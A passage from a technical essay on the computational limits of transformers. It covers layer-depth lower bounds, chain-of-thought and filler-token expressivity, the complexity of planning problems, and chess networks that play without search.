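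In their setup, a transformer with four layers can find the number by fetching the customer's name in the first layer and doing one lookup in each of the others. Chen and colleagues prove that three layers are not enough unless the network is very wide. In general, $L$ lookups are easy with $L + 1$ layers, but with $L$ layers they require

$$H d p > n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the length of each head's vectors and $p$ the number of bits per number. The product $Hdp$ measures how much information one position can collect in a layer.

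Shortcuts fail because the mask blocks access to later text. While the network processes the table of phone numbers, it can't use the tables of managers and branches, which come later. At those tables it can use the earlier ones, but the weekday and the emergency haven't appeared yet. It would have to prepare an answer for every combination, and with large enough tables these answers don't fit into its vectors. Encoders, which are transformers without a mask, can use text in both directions and need only about $\log L$ layers for $L$ lookups.

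The proof models the transformer as a conversation between players in a line, each holding one part of the prompt. In each round, which corresponds to one layer, players can question those holding earlier parts and receive short replies. The players who reply keep no memory of the questions, just as the mask prevents later text from changing what the network computes at earlier positions. Chen and colleagues show that after $L$ rounds, many versions of the first table would have produced the same replies. The last player must therefore give the same answer for all of them, although the correct answers differ.

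This reliance on the mask also made the result possible to prove. A similar bound for encoders, which don't have the mask, would imply a major advance on the limits of threshold circuits, where progress has been very slow.

The theorem is numerically much weaker than it sounds. With three layers the exponent is $1/4096$, so for a prompt of a million tokens the right-hand side is about 1.003, and every real network is wider than that. To rule out a network with $Hdp = 1{,}000$, the prompt would need more than $10^{12288}$ tokens. The theorem still proves, with no unproved assumption, that for some tasks a network with one fewer layer needs a width that grows with the length of the text. We can't use it to work out how many lookups a real model can chain.

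### Parallel training and its price

Transformers became practical to train because they process all positions at once, but this also limits the depth of their computation. A network that finishes any text in a fixed number of parallel rounds is a circuit of constant depth if each round is simple. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff, and they speculate that any architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits.

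They also mention that the limits might help, because a network that can express fewer kinds of computation has fewer wrong ones it could learn during training. They say they have no evidence for this.

State-space models give a good test of the tradeoff, because their designers wanted to combine fast training with the step-by-step memory of a recurrent network. A layer of such a model keeps a state $h$, a list of numbers that it updates at each token:

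$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the layer's input at position $i$, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. Each state depends on the one before, so the layer appears to take $n$ steps in sequence. But because the update only multiplies and adds, one can expand it into a sum:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \left(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j$$

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that for two designs, S4 and Mamba, TC0 circuits can compute this sum for all positions at once. In S4 the matrix $A$ is the same at every position, so the products are powers of $A$. In Mamba the matrix depends on the input, but it is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor, and the order of these multiplications doesn't matter. Shuffles are hard because their order does matter, and a diagonal matrix can't represent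 them. With a fixed number of layers, both designs therefore face the same limit as transformers.

The paper gives everyday forms of the shuffle problem, such as tracking who holds which coin as people trade, or which value is where as a program swaps the entries of a list. Another is working out the final chess board from a record that gives only the square each piece leaves and the square it reaches. This is at least as hard as composing shuffles of five objects, because sequences of moves can rearrange five pieces in any order. The usual chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

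Merrill and colleagues trained S4, Mamba, transformers and simple recurrent networks to compose shuffles. Only the recurrent networks learned to do this with a fixed number of layers, and they needed just one. The other models also did worse than recurrent networks on some easier tracking problems, though nobody had proved that they must fail at these. As with addition, a model can fail to learn a computation that its architecture allows.

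The researchers then let the full matrix $A_i$ depend on the input, so that it could represent any shuffle. One layer of this modified model learned the task, and they report that it can still train about as much in parallel as other state-space models. This is possible because neighbouring matrices can be merged in pairs, like the shuffles themselves, so combining them all takes about $\log n$ rounds. An architecture can therefore gain the ability to track a changing state by giving up only a little parallelism. But a fixed number of such layers remains within NC, so unless NC equals P, the modified model can't solve P-complete problems in one pass either.

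## What generated tokens add

The limits on a single pass stop applying once a network reads its own output, because each token it writes carries a result back to the first layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of dependent steps about 96,000 layers long. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the model's effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the text.

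### The shuffles as a loop

Under the usual conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compose lists of five-card shuffles of every length in one pass. A model that generates tokens can instead apply one shuffle at a time and write down each result. Suppose its vocabulary has a token for each of the 120 arrangements, the cards start in the order ABCDE, the first shuffle swaps the first two cards, and the second moves the last card to the front. The model writes ABCDE, then BACDE, then EBACD. To write the next arrangement, a pass needs only the latest arrangement and the next shuffle. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 such combinations, and the feed-forward part can store the result of each. Each pass looks up one result, however long the list is.

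The model also has to find the right shuffle in the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how attention can keep count. When the model is about to apply shuffle $k$, one head spreads its attention evenly over $k$ positions: the marker at the start of the text and the $k-1$ arrangements before the latest one. The value is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, so the average is $1/k$. The same trick gives shuffle $j$ in the prompt the number $1/j$. To match the two, the network turns each number $x$ into a vector and lets layer normalisation scale it to length one:

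$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+1)}}, \qquad \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y) = \frac{xy+1}{\sqrt{(x^2+1)(y^2+1)}}$$

The product reaches its maximum of 1 only when $x = y$, so the attention at step $k$ picks out shuffle $k$.

A transformer can run any machine with a fixed number of states in this way, generating about one token per input symbol. It helps that the state fits into one token. An arrangement of five cards takes about 7 bits to specify, and a token from a vocabulary of 37,000 can hold 15. In repeated squaring with a 600-digit modulus, each intermediate result has about 2,000 bits, so a model would need more than 130 tokens to pass it to the next step.

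### Running any program

Most programs use far more memory than a few tokens can hold. Even so, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Jorge Pérez and colleagues, 2019) proved that a transformer that reads its own output can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a fixed set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Any ordinary program can run on one, though more slowly.

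Their proof assumed numbers of unlimited precision and left out layer normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted it to transformers whose precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. Their version still idealises attention and slightly changes the normalisation, but the transformer generates only one token for each step of the machine it simulates.

Writing out the whole tape after every step would take too many tokens, so each token records only what changed: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The tokens serve as memory as well as adding sequential steps, because the model can work out from them what is on the tape. In each pass, the network adds up all the recorded moves to find where the head is now, then finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same cell and reads the symbol the machine wrote there. The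 feed-forward part applies the machine's rules, and the model writes the next token.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved limits in the other direction. Let $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ those that a transformer can solve by writing about $t$ tokens. For an input of length $n$, and ignoring logarithmic factors in the last term,

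$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(t^2 + n^2)$$

The squares appear because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. There is also a limit on memory. A computer can simulate the model by storing only the tokens written so far and recomputing everything else, so a model that writes $t$ tokens can't solve a problem that needs much more than $t + \log n$ cells of memory.

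| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Nothing outside L |
| About $n$ | Anything a Turing machine can do in about $n$ steps, and tracking five cards through $n$ shuffles |
| About $n^2$ | Also finding a route through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P, including circuit evaluation |

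The last row is exact because the inclusion holds in both directions. A transformer that generates a polynomial number of tokens can run any polynomial-time program, and a computer can simulate that transformer in polynomial time.

A logarithmic number of tokens adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific problem for which it would help. Li and colleagues prove that a model with fixed precision stays within AC0 even if it writes about $\log n$ tokens, because a circuit can check every possible text at once and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have produced. If each token is 0 or 1, there are only $n$ possible texts of $\log_2 n$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 37,000 there are about $n^{15}$, which is polynomial but far too many for any circuit people could build. The theorem therefore does not settle how much twenty well-chosen tokens might help a real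 model.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues also show by construction that a transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by generating $T$ tokens, however deep the circuit is. They number the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed it. The vector that marks each position in the text also stores the type of the next gate and the index numbers of its two inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs from the text, the feed-forward part applies AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the result as its next token.

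The construction works with fixed precision and with vectors whose length grows only as $\log n$. Without written tokens, a model with fixed precision can't compute parity on long strings, so for such models the gain from writing doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. The construction shows that for any given circuit, some transformer can run it, but the circuit's wiring is built into the model, and a different input length may need different weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation is closer to how people use language models, since one set of weights runs a program on inputs of every length.

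Feng and colleagues chose tasks that look more like schoolwork. One is to evaluate an arithmetic expression and the other is to solve a system of linear equations, both with numbers modulo a fixed prime so that every number is a single token. If TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't give the answers directly for inputs of every size. With written steps, a transformer of fixed size can solve both, using five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. For arithmetic it carries out one operation at a time and copies the rest of the expression:

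$$(2+3)\times 2-4 \;=\; 5\times 2-4 \;=\; 10-4 \;=\; 6$$

To solve equations, the transformer eliminates one variable at a time, as students learn to do. Attention does the copying, and the feed-forward part multiplies numbers and looks up results. The written steps use ordinary mathematical notation, so readable text can supply the missing depth. This doesn't settle whether a model has to use readable text.

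Feng and colleagues extend the result to dynamic programming, a general method that splits a problem into smaller ones and solves each using the stored answers to earlier ones. To find the shortest route to a city, for example, a program can start with the towns next to the destination and work backwards, using the distances it has already found. A transformer can do this by writing out the whole series of answers. Feng and colleagues also prove that, if the same conjecture holds, a transformer cannot solve some dynamic programming problems in a single pass. One such problem is deciding whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence.

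### How long the text has to be

These constructions show how many tokens are enough. To show that a task needs many tokens, a proof has to rule out every possible way of writing out the steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks in which each head attends to a single position. It extends Hahn's method of fixing some input symbols to control where the heads attend. After that, each written token depends on only a few of the remaining symbols, and fixing those few for every token determines the chain and therefore the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the input is still free, and flipping one free bit changes the parity without changing the model's answer. A hard-attention model therefore needs a number of tokens proportional to the length of the string to compute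 parity.

The same method shows that, for any task a machine with a fixed number of states can do, a hard-attention transformer either can do it without writing anything or needs a number of tokens proportional to the input's length. Five-card shuffles are in the second group. Merging them in pairs takes only ten rounds for a list of 1,000, but the first round alone produces 500 merged shuffles, so a model that wrote down every merged shuffle would save few tokens.

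Amiri and colleagues also consider finding the median of a list, multiplying two $N$-bit numbers and finding a route through one-way streets, all of which need at least linearly many tokens. The usual school method for multiplication takes about $N^2$ steps, but they construct a chain of about $N \log N$ tokens, which is close to the minimum. The small transformers they trained on parity still succeeded when the chain included only every second or third step, but generally failed when it left out more.

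Hard attention makes these bounds stricter than they would be for a real model, because softmax attention can count the 1s in a string by averaging. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic transformers could learn to solve such problems with much shorter chains.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different limit, the amount of information a model can use to produce one token. In its formal model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), wherever the text is cut, information from before the cut reaches the part after it only through a summary of $a$ bits and at most $b$ tokens that attention fetches. Both numbers stay fixed as the text gets longer. Under this limit, the number of generated tokens needed grows at least linearly with the length of the input for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, deciding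 whether any two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number, and finding a route.

The proof for a single token starts with more than $2^a$ different beginnings for the text, so two of them must produce the same summary. It uses two for which attention also fetches the same tokens, then adds an ending that makes the correct answers differ. The model has the same information in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues extend this to chains of thought by making the two cases agree at every written token.

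The two approaches give different results for parity. It is easy for a BAPO, since one bit can record whether the number of 1s so far is even, but difficult for hard attention. The minimum reasoning length therefore depends on which limit of real transformers the theorist models. Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, on their three tasks. Its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input, and limiting its length made the answers much worse. Some hard tasks need less text. The number of tokens needed to follow a chain of pointers depends on the length of the chain, not the size of the list.

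Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that more tokens always make more problems solvable. For any reasonable $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}\!\left(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\right)$$

For instance, some problem is solvable with $n^{2.02}$ tokens but not with $n^2$. A cruder version follows from the simulations above and the known theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time:

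$$\mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(t^3) \subsetneq \mathrm{TIME}(t^9) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t^9)$$

To refine this cruder result, Le and colleagues add blanks to the input, which makes the same number of written tokens a smaller power of the input's length. If raising the exponent slightly once gave the model no new abilities, the same padding argument would mean that raising it again gave none either, and so on for every larger exponent. That would contradict the cruder result. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it also doesn't identify an everyday problem that requires the extra tokens.

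### Summaries and a single neuron

A long computation may need little memory at any one time. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, study models that generate some text, summarise their progress and continue from the summary alone. Such a model can still simulate a Turing machine using a few tokens per step, but the text it has to keep in context grows only with the machine's memory use. A program that solves a Sudoku by search, for instance, may try thousands of possibilities, but at any moment it needs only the grid and a record of its current guesses.

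Their construction is also closer to real networks than most earlier ones, because it uses ordinary softmax attention and rounds to low precision. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. But the number of layers and the width grow slowly, as the logarithm of the running time or, with summaries, of the memory. When they trained small transformers to imitate a Sudoku search, models with summaries reliably solved very hard grids, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text grew too long. Making the models larger helped, as the theory predicts. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

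*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) reduces the network to a single neuron with no attention and no layers. The neuron multiplies each bit of the text by a weight, adds up the results and appends 1 to the text if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise, then repeats this on the longer text. The paper proves that one such neuron can simulate any circuit of $s$ threshold gates in about $s^2$ steps, however deep the circuit is. The input first goes through a fixed conversion that doesn't depend on the circuit.

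The neuron has only one set of weights for all the gates, and each weight applies to whatever bit lies a certain distance back in the text. If three gates wrote their results at steps 1, 2 and 3, the weight for a distance of one step would have to serve both the wire from the first gate to the second and the wire from the second to the third. Magen and colleagues avoid this conflict by having the gates write at steps that form a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which every pair has a different difference. In the set 1, 2, 5, 7, for example, the six differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each distance then belongs to only one wire and can have its own weight.

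A single neuron has almost no depth, so nearly all the sequential computation must come from the loop. This supports the third premise of the architecture explanation and suggests that the premise doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers. But the neuron's weights must describe the whole circuit, and it can read its earlier results. Feng and colleagues prove that fixed-size recurrent networks, which carry forward only a limited state, can't solve the arithmetic and equation tasks in the same written format. A loop is therefore most useful when the network can read its earlier output.

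### Filler tokens

A generated token returns a result to the first layer and gives the network another position at which to compute. Experimenters can separate these two effects with filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Each dot adds a position with its own vector at every layer, but it carries no result from the top layer back to the bottom. Because the dots are fixed in advance, the network can process them all at the same time. Filler tokens therefore add parallel work without adding depth.

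Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens stays within TC0, by the same argument as for a single pass but applied to a longer text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that such transformers can solve every problem in TC0, so they can solve exactly the problems in that class. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a problem in TC0 by a logical formula about positions in the text, such as "there are positions $i$ and $j$ with the same symbol". For a formula with $k$ variables and a text of $n$ tokens, they use $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each way to assign positions to the variables. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula for all the assignments at once. A formula with three variables would take a billion filler tokens for a text of 1,000 tokens.

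In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal combine filler, which makes the computation wider, with repeated passes through a block of layers, which make it deeper. If the number of repetitions can grow as any fixed power of $\log n$, the combination solves exactly the problems in NC. Unless NC equals P, it still cannot solve circuit evaluation, which a transformer can solve with ordinary written steps.

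Pfau and colleagues tested filler dots on a task well suited to parallel computation. Given a list of items, each made up of a few digits, the model has to decide whether any three sum to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Twelve items form 66 pairs. In the proposed solution, one layer computes the sum of a different pair at each dot, and the next layer checks whether a third item brings that sum to zero. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match. A small transformer with four layers reached 100% accuracy with dots and failed without them.

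The model learned to use the dots only because its training also included written solutions that split the work into independent pairs. Training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on standard tests with filler than without it.

Amiri and colleagues prove that a transformer with hard attention cannot compute parity with any polynomial number of filler dots, although it can with a linear number of written steps. In their experiments, dots helped much less than written steps, even when there were many more dots than input tokens.

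Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, on short systems of equations. A typical problem gives $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$, among other equations, and asks for $3da - 79$, which is 164. Filler raised the model's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well on most tasks, and filler placed before the question didn't help. When the model had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%.

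Brauer and colleagues converted the vectors at the dots in each layer into the tokens they came closest to predicting. With filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared at different dots, but in the same order from lower to higher layers as in a single pass without filler. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation therefore looked like one pass spread over more positions. The researchers also copied the stored keys and values at the dots from one problem into another. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer, so the model was using what it had computed at the dots.

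OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern. Without any written reasoning, it solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Appending the numbers from 1 to 10 to each question raised this by about 2 points, appending 1 to 100 raised it by more than 9, and appending 1 to 500 raised it by about 12. Extending the sequence to 1,000 brought no further gain. On graduate-level science questions, 500 filler tokens added only about 4 points, and on some numerical questions about strategy, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

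Gains would plateau if extra positions helped only until the number of layers became the limit, but a plateau could also have other causes, such as a long run of irrelevant numbers making the question harder to find. Either way, the gains show that a model can fail at a problem in one pass even when it has enough layers to solve it. Experimenters who find that a chain of thought helps a model should therefore also try filler of the same length. If filler helps just as much, the model didn't need the extra depth.

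### Expressible and learnable

All the constructions in this section use weights that theorists chose by hand. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The upper limits hold for every choice of weights, so they also apply to trained models. Merrill and Sabharwal make this distinction in their 2023 paper. The theorems therefore establish that written tokens can supply the missing depth, but showing that trained models use them that way takes experiments.

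Magen and colleagues show that their single neuron can efficiently learn to reproduce any polynomial-time program if each training example includes every intermediate step. If the examples include only the final answers, learning is hard in general, assuming some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In one experiment, they trained a neuron on the step-by-step activations of a small image classifier, and the neuron agreed with the classifier on about 99% of test images.

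Reasoning models learn partly from rewards for final answers, but they also learn from examples of step-by-step reasoning, so they aren't fully in the hard case. Magen and colleagues note that pretraining text often contains worked solutions, and developers add more examples later.

Generated tokens also help models learn functions that transformers can express without them. A transformer can compute parity in one pass, but Amiri and colleagues report that training rarely finds a way to do this for long strings unless the model can write out intermediate steps. They cite the explanation that parity is highly sensitive to its input. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so the weights have to be set very precisely, and training tends not to settle on such weights. Written steps largely remove this problem because each token then depends on only a few others.

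Multiplication shows the same difficulty. It is in TC0, so depth is no obstacle in principle, but the small transformers that Amiri and colleagues trained to multiply without writing out the steps did badly on numbers longer than those in training. They did worst on the middle digits, which are the most sensitive to changes in the input. The same models succeeded at every length tested when they wrote the steps out. A model may therefore depend on written steps for a task its layers could handle, because training did not produce the weights to do it in one pass.

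## Whether planning needs many steps in sequence

As with multiplication, writing may help models plan even if planning doesn't need the extra depth. Whether planning needs it depends on which version of the planning problem the model has to solve. Some of the versions computer scientists have defined can be solved quickly in parallel, while others are too hard in general even for a model with a long chain of thought.

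### From maps to rules

In the simplest version, the planner gets a complete map that lists every possible situation and every action that leads from one situation to another. It must decide whether some sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. This is the same problem as deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, which is complete for NL. If TC0 differs from NL, no fixed number of layers is enough for maps of every size. But because the doubling method works here, the number of layers a transformer needs grows only as the logarithm of the map's size. Planning on a known map therefore gives the architecture explanation little support.

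A Markov decision process adds chance. The input again lists every situation, or state, but each action earns a reward and leads to various states with given probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the problem is to decide whether any policy earns at least a given amount on average. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem is P-complete. They also showed that it can be solved very quickly in parallel if chance plays no part.

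Chance makes the difference because it prevents steps from merging. A planner can work backwards from the end, computing the value of each state $s$ from the values one step later:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$. If nothing is random, finding the best two-step route between two states only requires choosing the best halfway point. When outcomes are random, the second action should depend on where the first one led, so a merged step needs a separate choice for every outcome. The number of possible merged steps soon becomes too large to list.

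Any circuit of AND and OR gates can be turned into such a process by making each gate a state. At an OR gate, the planner chooses which input wire to follow back, while at an AND gate a coin toss determines the wire. The planner earns 1 if it ends at an input bit of 1 and nothing otherwise. The circuit outputs 1 exactly when some policy earns 1 on average. Evaluating such circuits is P-complete. Unless NC equals P, even a network whose depth grows as $\log n$ can't solve every Markov decision process, but a model that writes polynomially many tokens can.

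For most real problems, a complete list of situations would be far too long. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) describes a planning problem as a compact description of a graph in which the planner has to find a path. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses the simplest form of STRIPS, the standard language for such descriptions. In this form, a state is a set of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and postconditions, which it brings about. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from the initial state to one where all the goals hold.

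Bylander proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. This is true even if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions.

One reason planning can need many steps in sequence is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. Suppose 30 switches in a row are all off. You may flip the rightmost switch at any time, but you may flip any other switch only when the one to its right is on and all those further right are off. This puzzle can be described with 60 simple actions, one to turn each switch on and one to turn it off, but reaching the state where only the leftmost switch is on takes $2^{30} - 1$ moves, more than a billion.

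A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve STRIPS planning in one pass, and this doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Everything it can compute that way lies in L, and theorists have proved that polynomial memory solves problems that logarithmic memory can't. A chain of thought with polynomially many tokens extends this only to P, so it isn't enough either unless P equals PSPACE. If the plan may have only polynomially many steps, the problem becomes NP-complete, according to a 1998 result that *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) cites.

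| What the planner receives | Complexity | A fixed number of layers fails on some inputs | Polynomially many tokens are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full map with certain outcomes | NL-complete | if TC0 ≠ NL | yes |
| A full map with chance | P-complete | if TC0 ≠ P | yes |
| STRIPS rules and a polynomial limit on plan length | NP-complete | if TC0 ≠ NP | only if P = NP |
| STRIPS rules with no such limit | PSPACE-complete | with no conjecture | only if P = PSPACE |

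Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, found that the complexity of decision problems over a limited number of steps depends on how the input describes the process and what kind of policy the planner may use. The problems range from highly parallel classes such as NL up to exponential space.

The architecture explanation fits planning under chance on a full map much better than it fits the hardest versions of planning, because written tokens there provide the sequential steps that a single pass lacks. In the puzzle with 30 switches, doubling would still show which states can reach which others after 30 rounds, but it would have to track about $10^{18}$ pairs of states, so the main obstacle is the total amount of work. Liu and colleagues accept that for problems harder than P, exponential computation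 matters more than sequential steps.

### Predicting what a plan would do

A planner also has to work out the result of a sequence of actions. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) studies whether transformers trained to check short plans can check longer ones. It distinguishes ordinary STRIPS actions from actions with conditional effects, whose effects depend on the current state.

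Checking a plan takes more depth when actions can have conditional effects. With ordinary STRIPS actions, a condition holds at some point in the plan if the last action that affected it made it true, or if it was true at the start and no action has affected it. A constant-depth circuit can check this for every action and condition at once, much as it finds the carries in a sum. An action with conditional effects can be "if wires 3 and 5 are on, turn on wire 8". A list of such actions can evaluate any circuit gate by gate, so checking the plan is P-complete.

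Many everyday plans are close to the shallow case. Packing a bag, locking the door and catching a bus each have much the same effect whatever steps came before. A series of computer commands is often closer to the deep case, because what one command does can depend on the files that earlier commands left.

### Easy cases and stored policies

These complexity results concern the hardest inputs, and typical ones can be much easier. In the blocks world, a standard test for planning programs, a robot rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but as Bylander points out, the robot can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. With $N$ blocks, this takes fewer than $2N$ moves and no search.

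A planner can also store a policy in advance. Schoppers examined universal plans, which specify an action for every state the planner might meet, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994). By his estimate, a world of $N$ blocks has about $N^N$ states, or ten billion for ten blocks, but universal plans for it grow only as $N^3$. They stay small because their rules contain variables, so a single rule such as "if you need block $x$ and something is on top of it, remove that first" covers a huge number of states.

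Compact policies don't exist for every planning problem. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, proved that universal plans of polynomial size and running time can't meet even a weak standard of completeness (roughly, reaching the goal when a route exists). The result holds unless infinitely many complexity classes above NP are equal, which theorists consider unlikely. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) gives a more favourable result for particular kinds of problem. It derives upper limits on the size of the circuit a policy needs from the length of the plan and its "regression width", roughly the number of conditions a planner must track at once while working back from the goal.

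Much of what people ask language models to plan probably has such a policy. For instance, setting up a web server follows a familiar procedure with a few local changes, and that procedure appears many times in training text.

### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before. Chess programs normally examine many thousands of possible continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to play without this search. For positions from 10 million human games, Stockfish, the strongest chess program, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move. The 15 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict them. To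 choose a move, it evaluates each legal move in a separate pass and takes the best. The passes don't depend on one another, so they add no depth.

The network reached 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, a rating that Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit used to produce the training data, reached 2713. On this scale, a 400-point lead means scoring about 91%. The network also had some help from search. It had no record of its earlier moves, so in a won position it sometimes switched between ways of winning and failed to finish the game. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five looked certain to win and Stockfish agreed.

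Later networks are stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million parameters to imitate a search program's choices. It was rated 2374 when it chose its move in a single pass and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2299 on the same scale. The single-pass version used less than 2% as much computation as the older network. But ratings depend heavily on the opponents. In games against Stockfish, *CHSM8* (2026) rated the older network at 2505 and a version half its size at 2584. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster" because nobody has tested these networks in games at slow, classical time limits.

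Miłosz and colleagues also tested Monroe and colleagues' network on puzzles where it could force checkmate in one to five moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that this network has 15 layers. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move the network made kept the forced mate available, so longer puzzles gave it more chances to fail, even if every move was equally hard. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing each success rate by the rate for puzzles one move shorter. This correction assumes that a correct first move leaves a position about as hard as an average puzzle of that shorter length.

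| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The network does worse on puzzles that require looking further ahead, as one would expect if it ran out of layers. But some of its failures have another cause. Further training raised its success on mates in four from 77% to 81% without adding a layer, and in 71% of the puzzles it failed, the correct move was the one it ranked second. Ruoss and colleagues also compared smaller networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. The 8-layer network solved 79.5% of puzzles, the 16-layer network 81.3% and the 32-layer network 79.5%. The deeper networks were also narrower, so this comparison can't show the effect of adding layers while keeping the width the same.

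Search still makes a large difference. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 using its network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. It ran at most 16 searches at a time, so 100,000 searches took more than 6,000 rounds in sequence. The gain comes from more total computation as well as more sequential steps.

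Making a model predict future moves before it picks one can have a similar effect. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a network that did this was rated 653 points higher than one trained to output the best move directly. It predicted the future moves by diffusion, which refines a rough draft over several passes, so some of the gain may come from the extra passes rather than the plan.

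Chess networks therefore show that a shallow network can store much of what a search would find. Stockfish did the sequential work earlier, when it analysed the training positions. A language model could similarly store results for kinds of problem that appeared often in its training data, but it has no stored results for a problem unlike any of them.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues make the strongest case that real decisions need sequential computation. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how systems change, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They also prove that doing even fairly well at some decision problems requires sequential computation.

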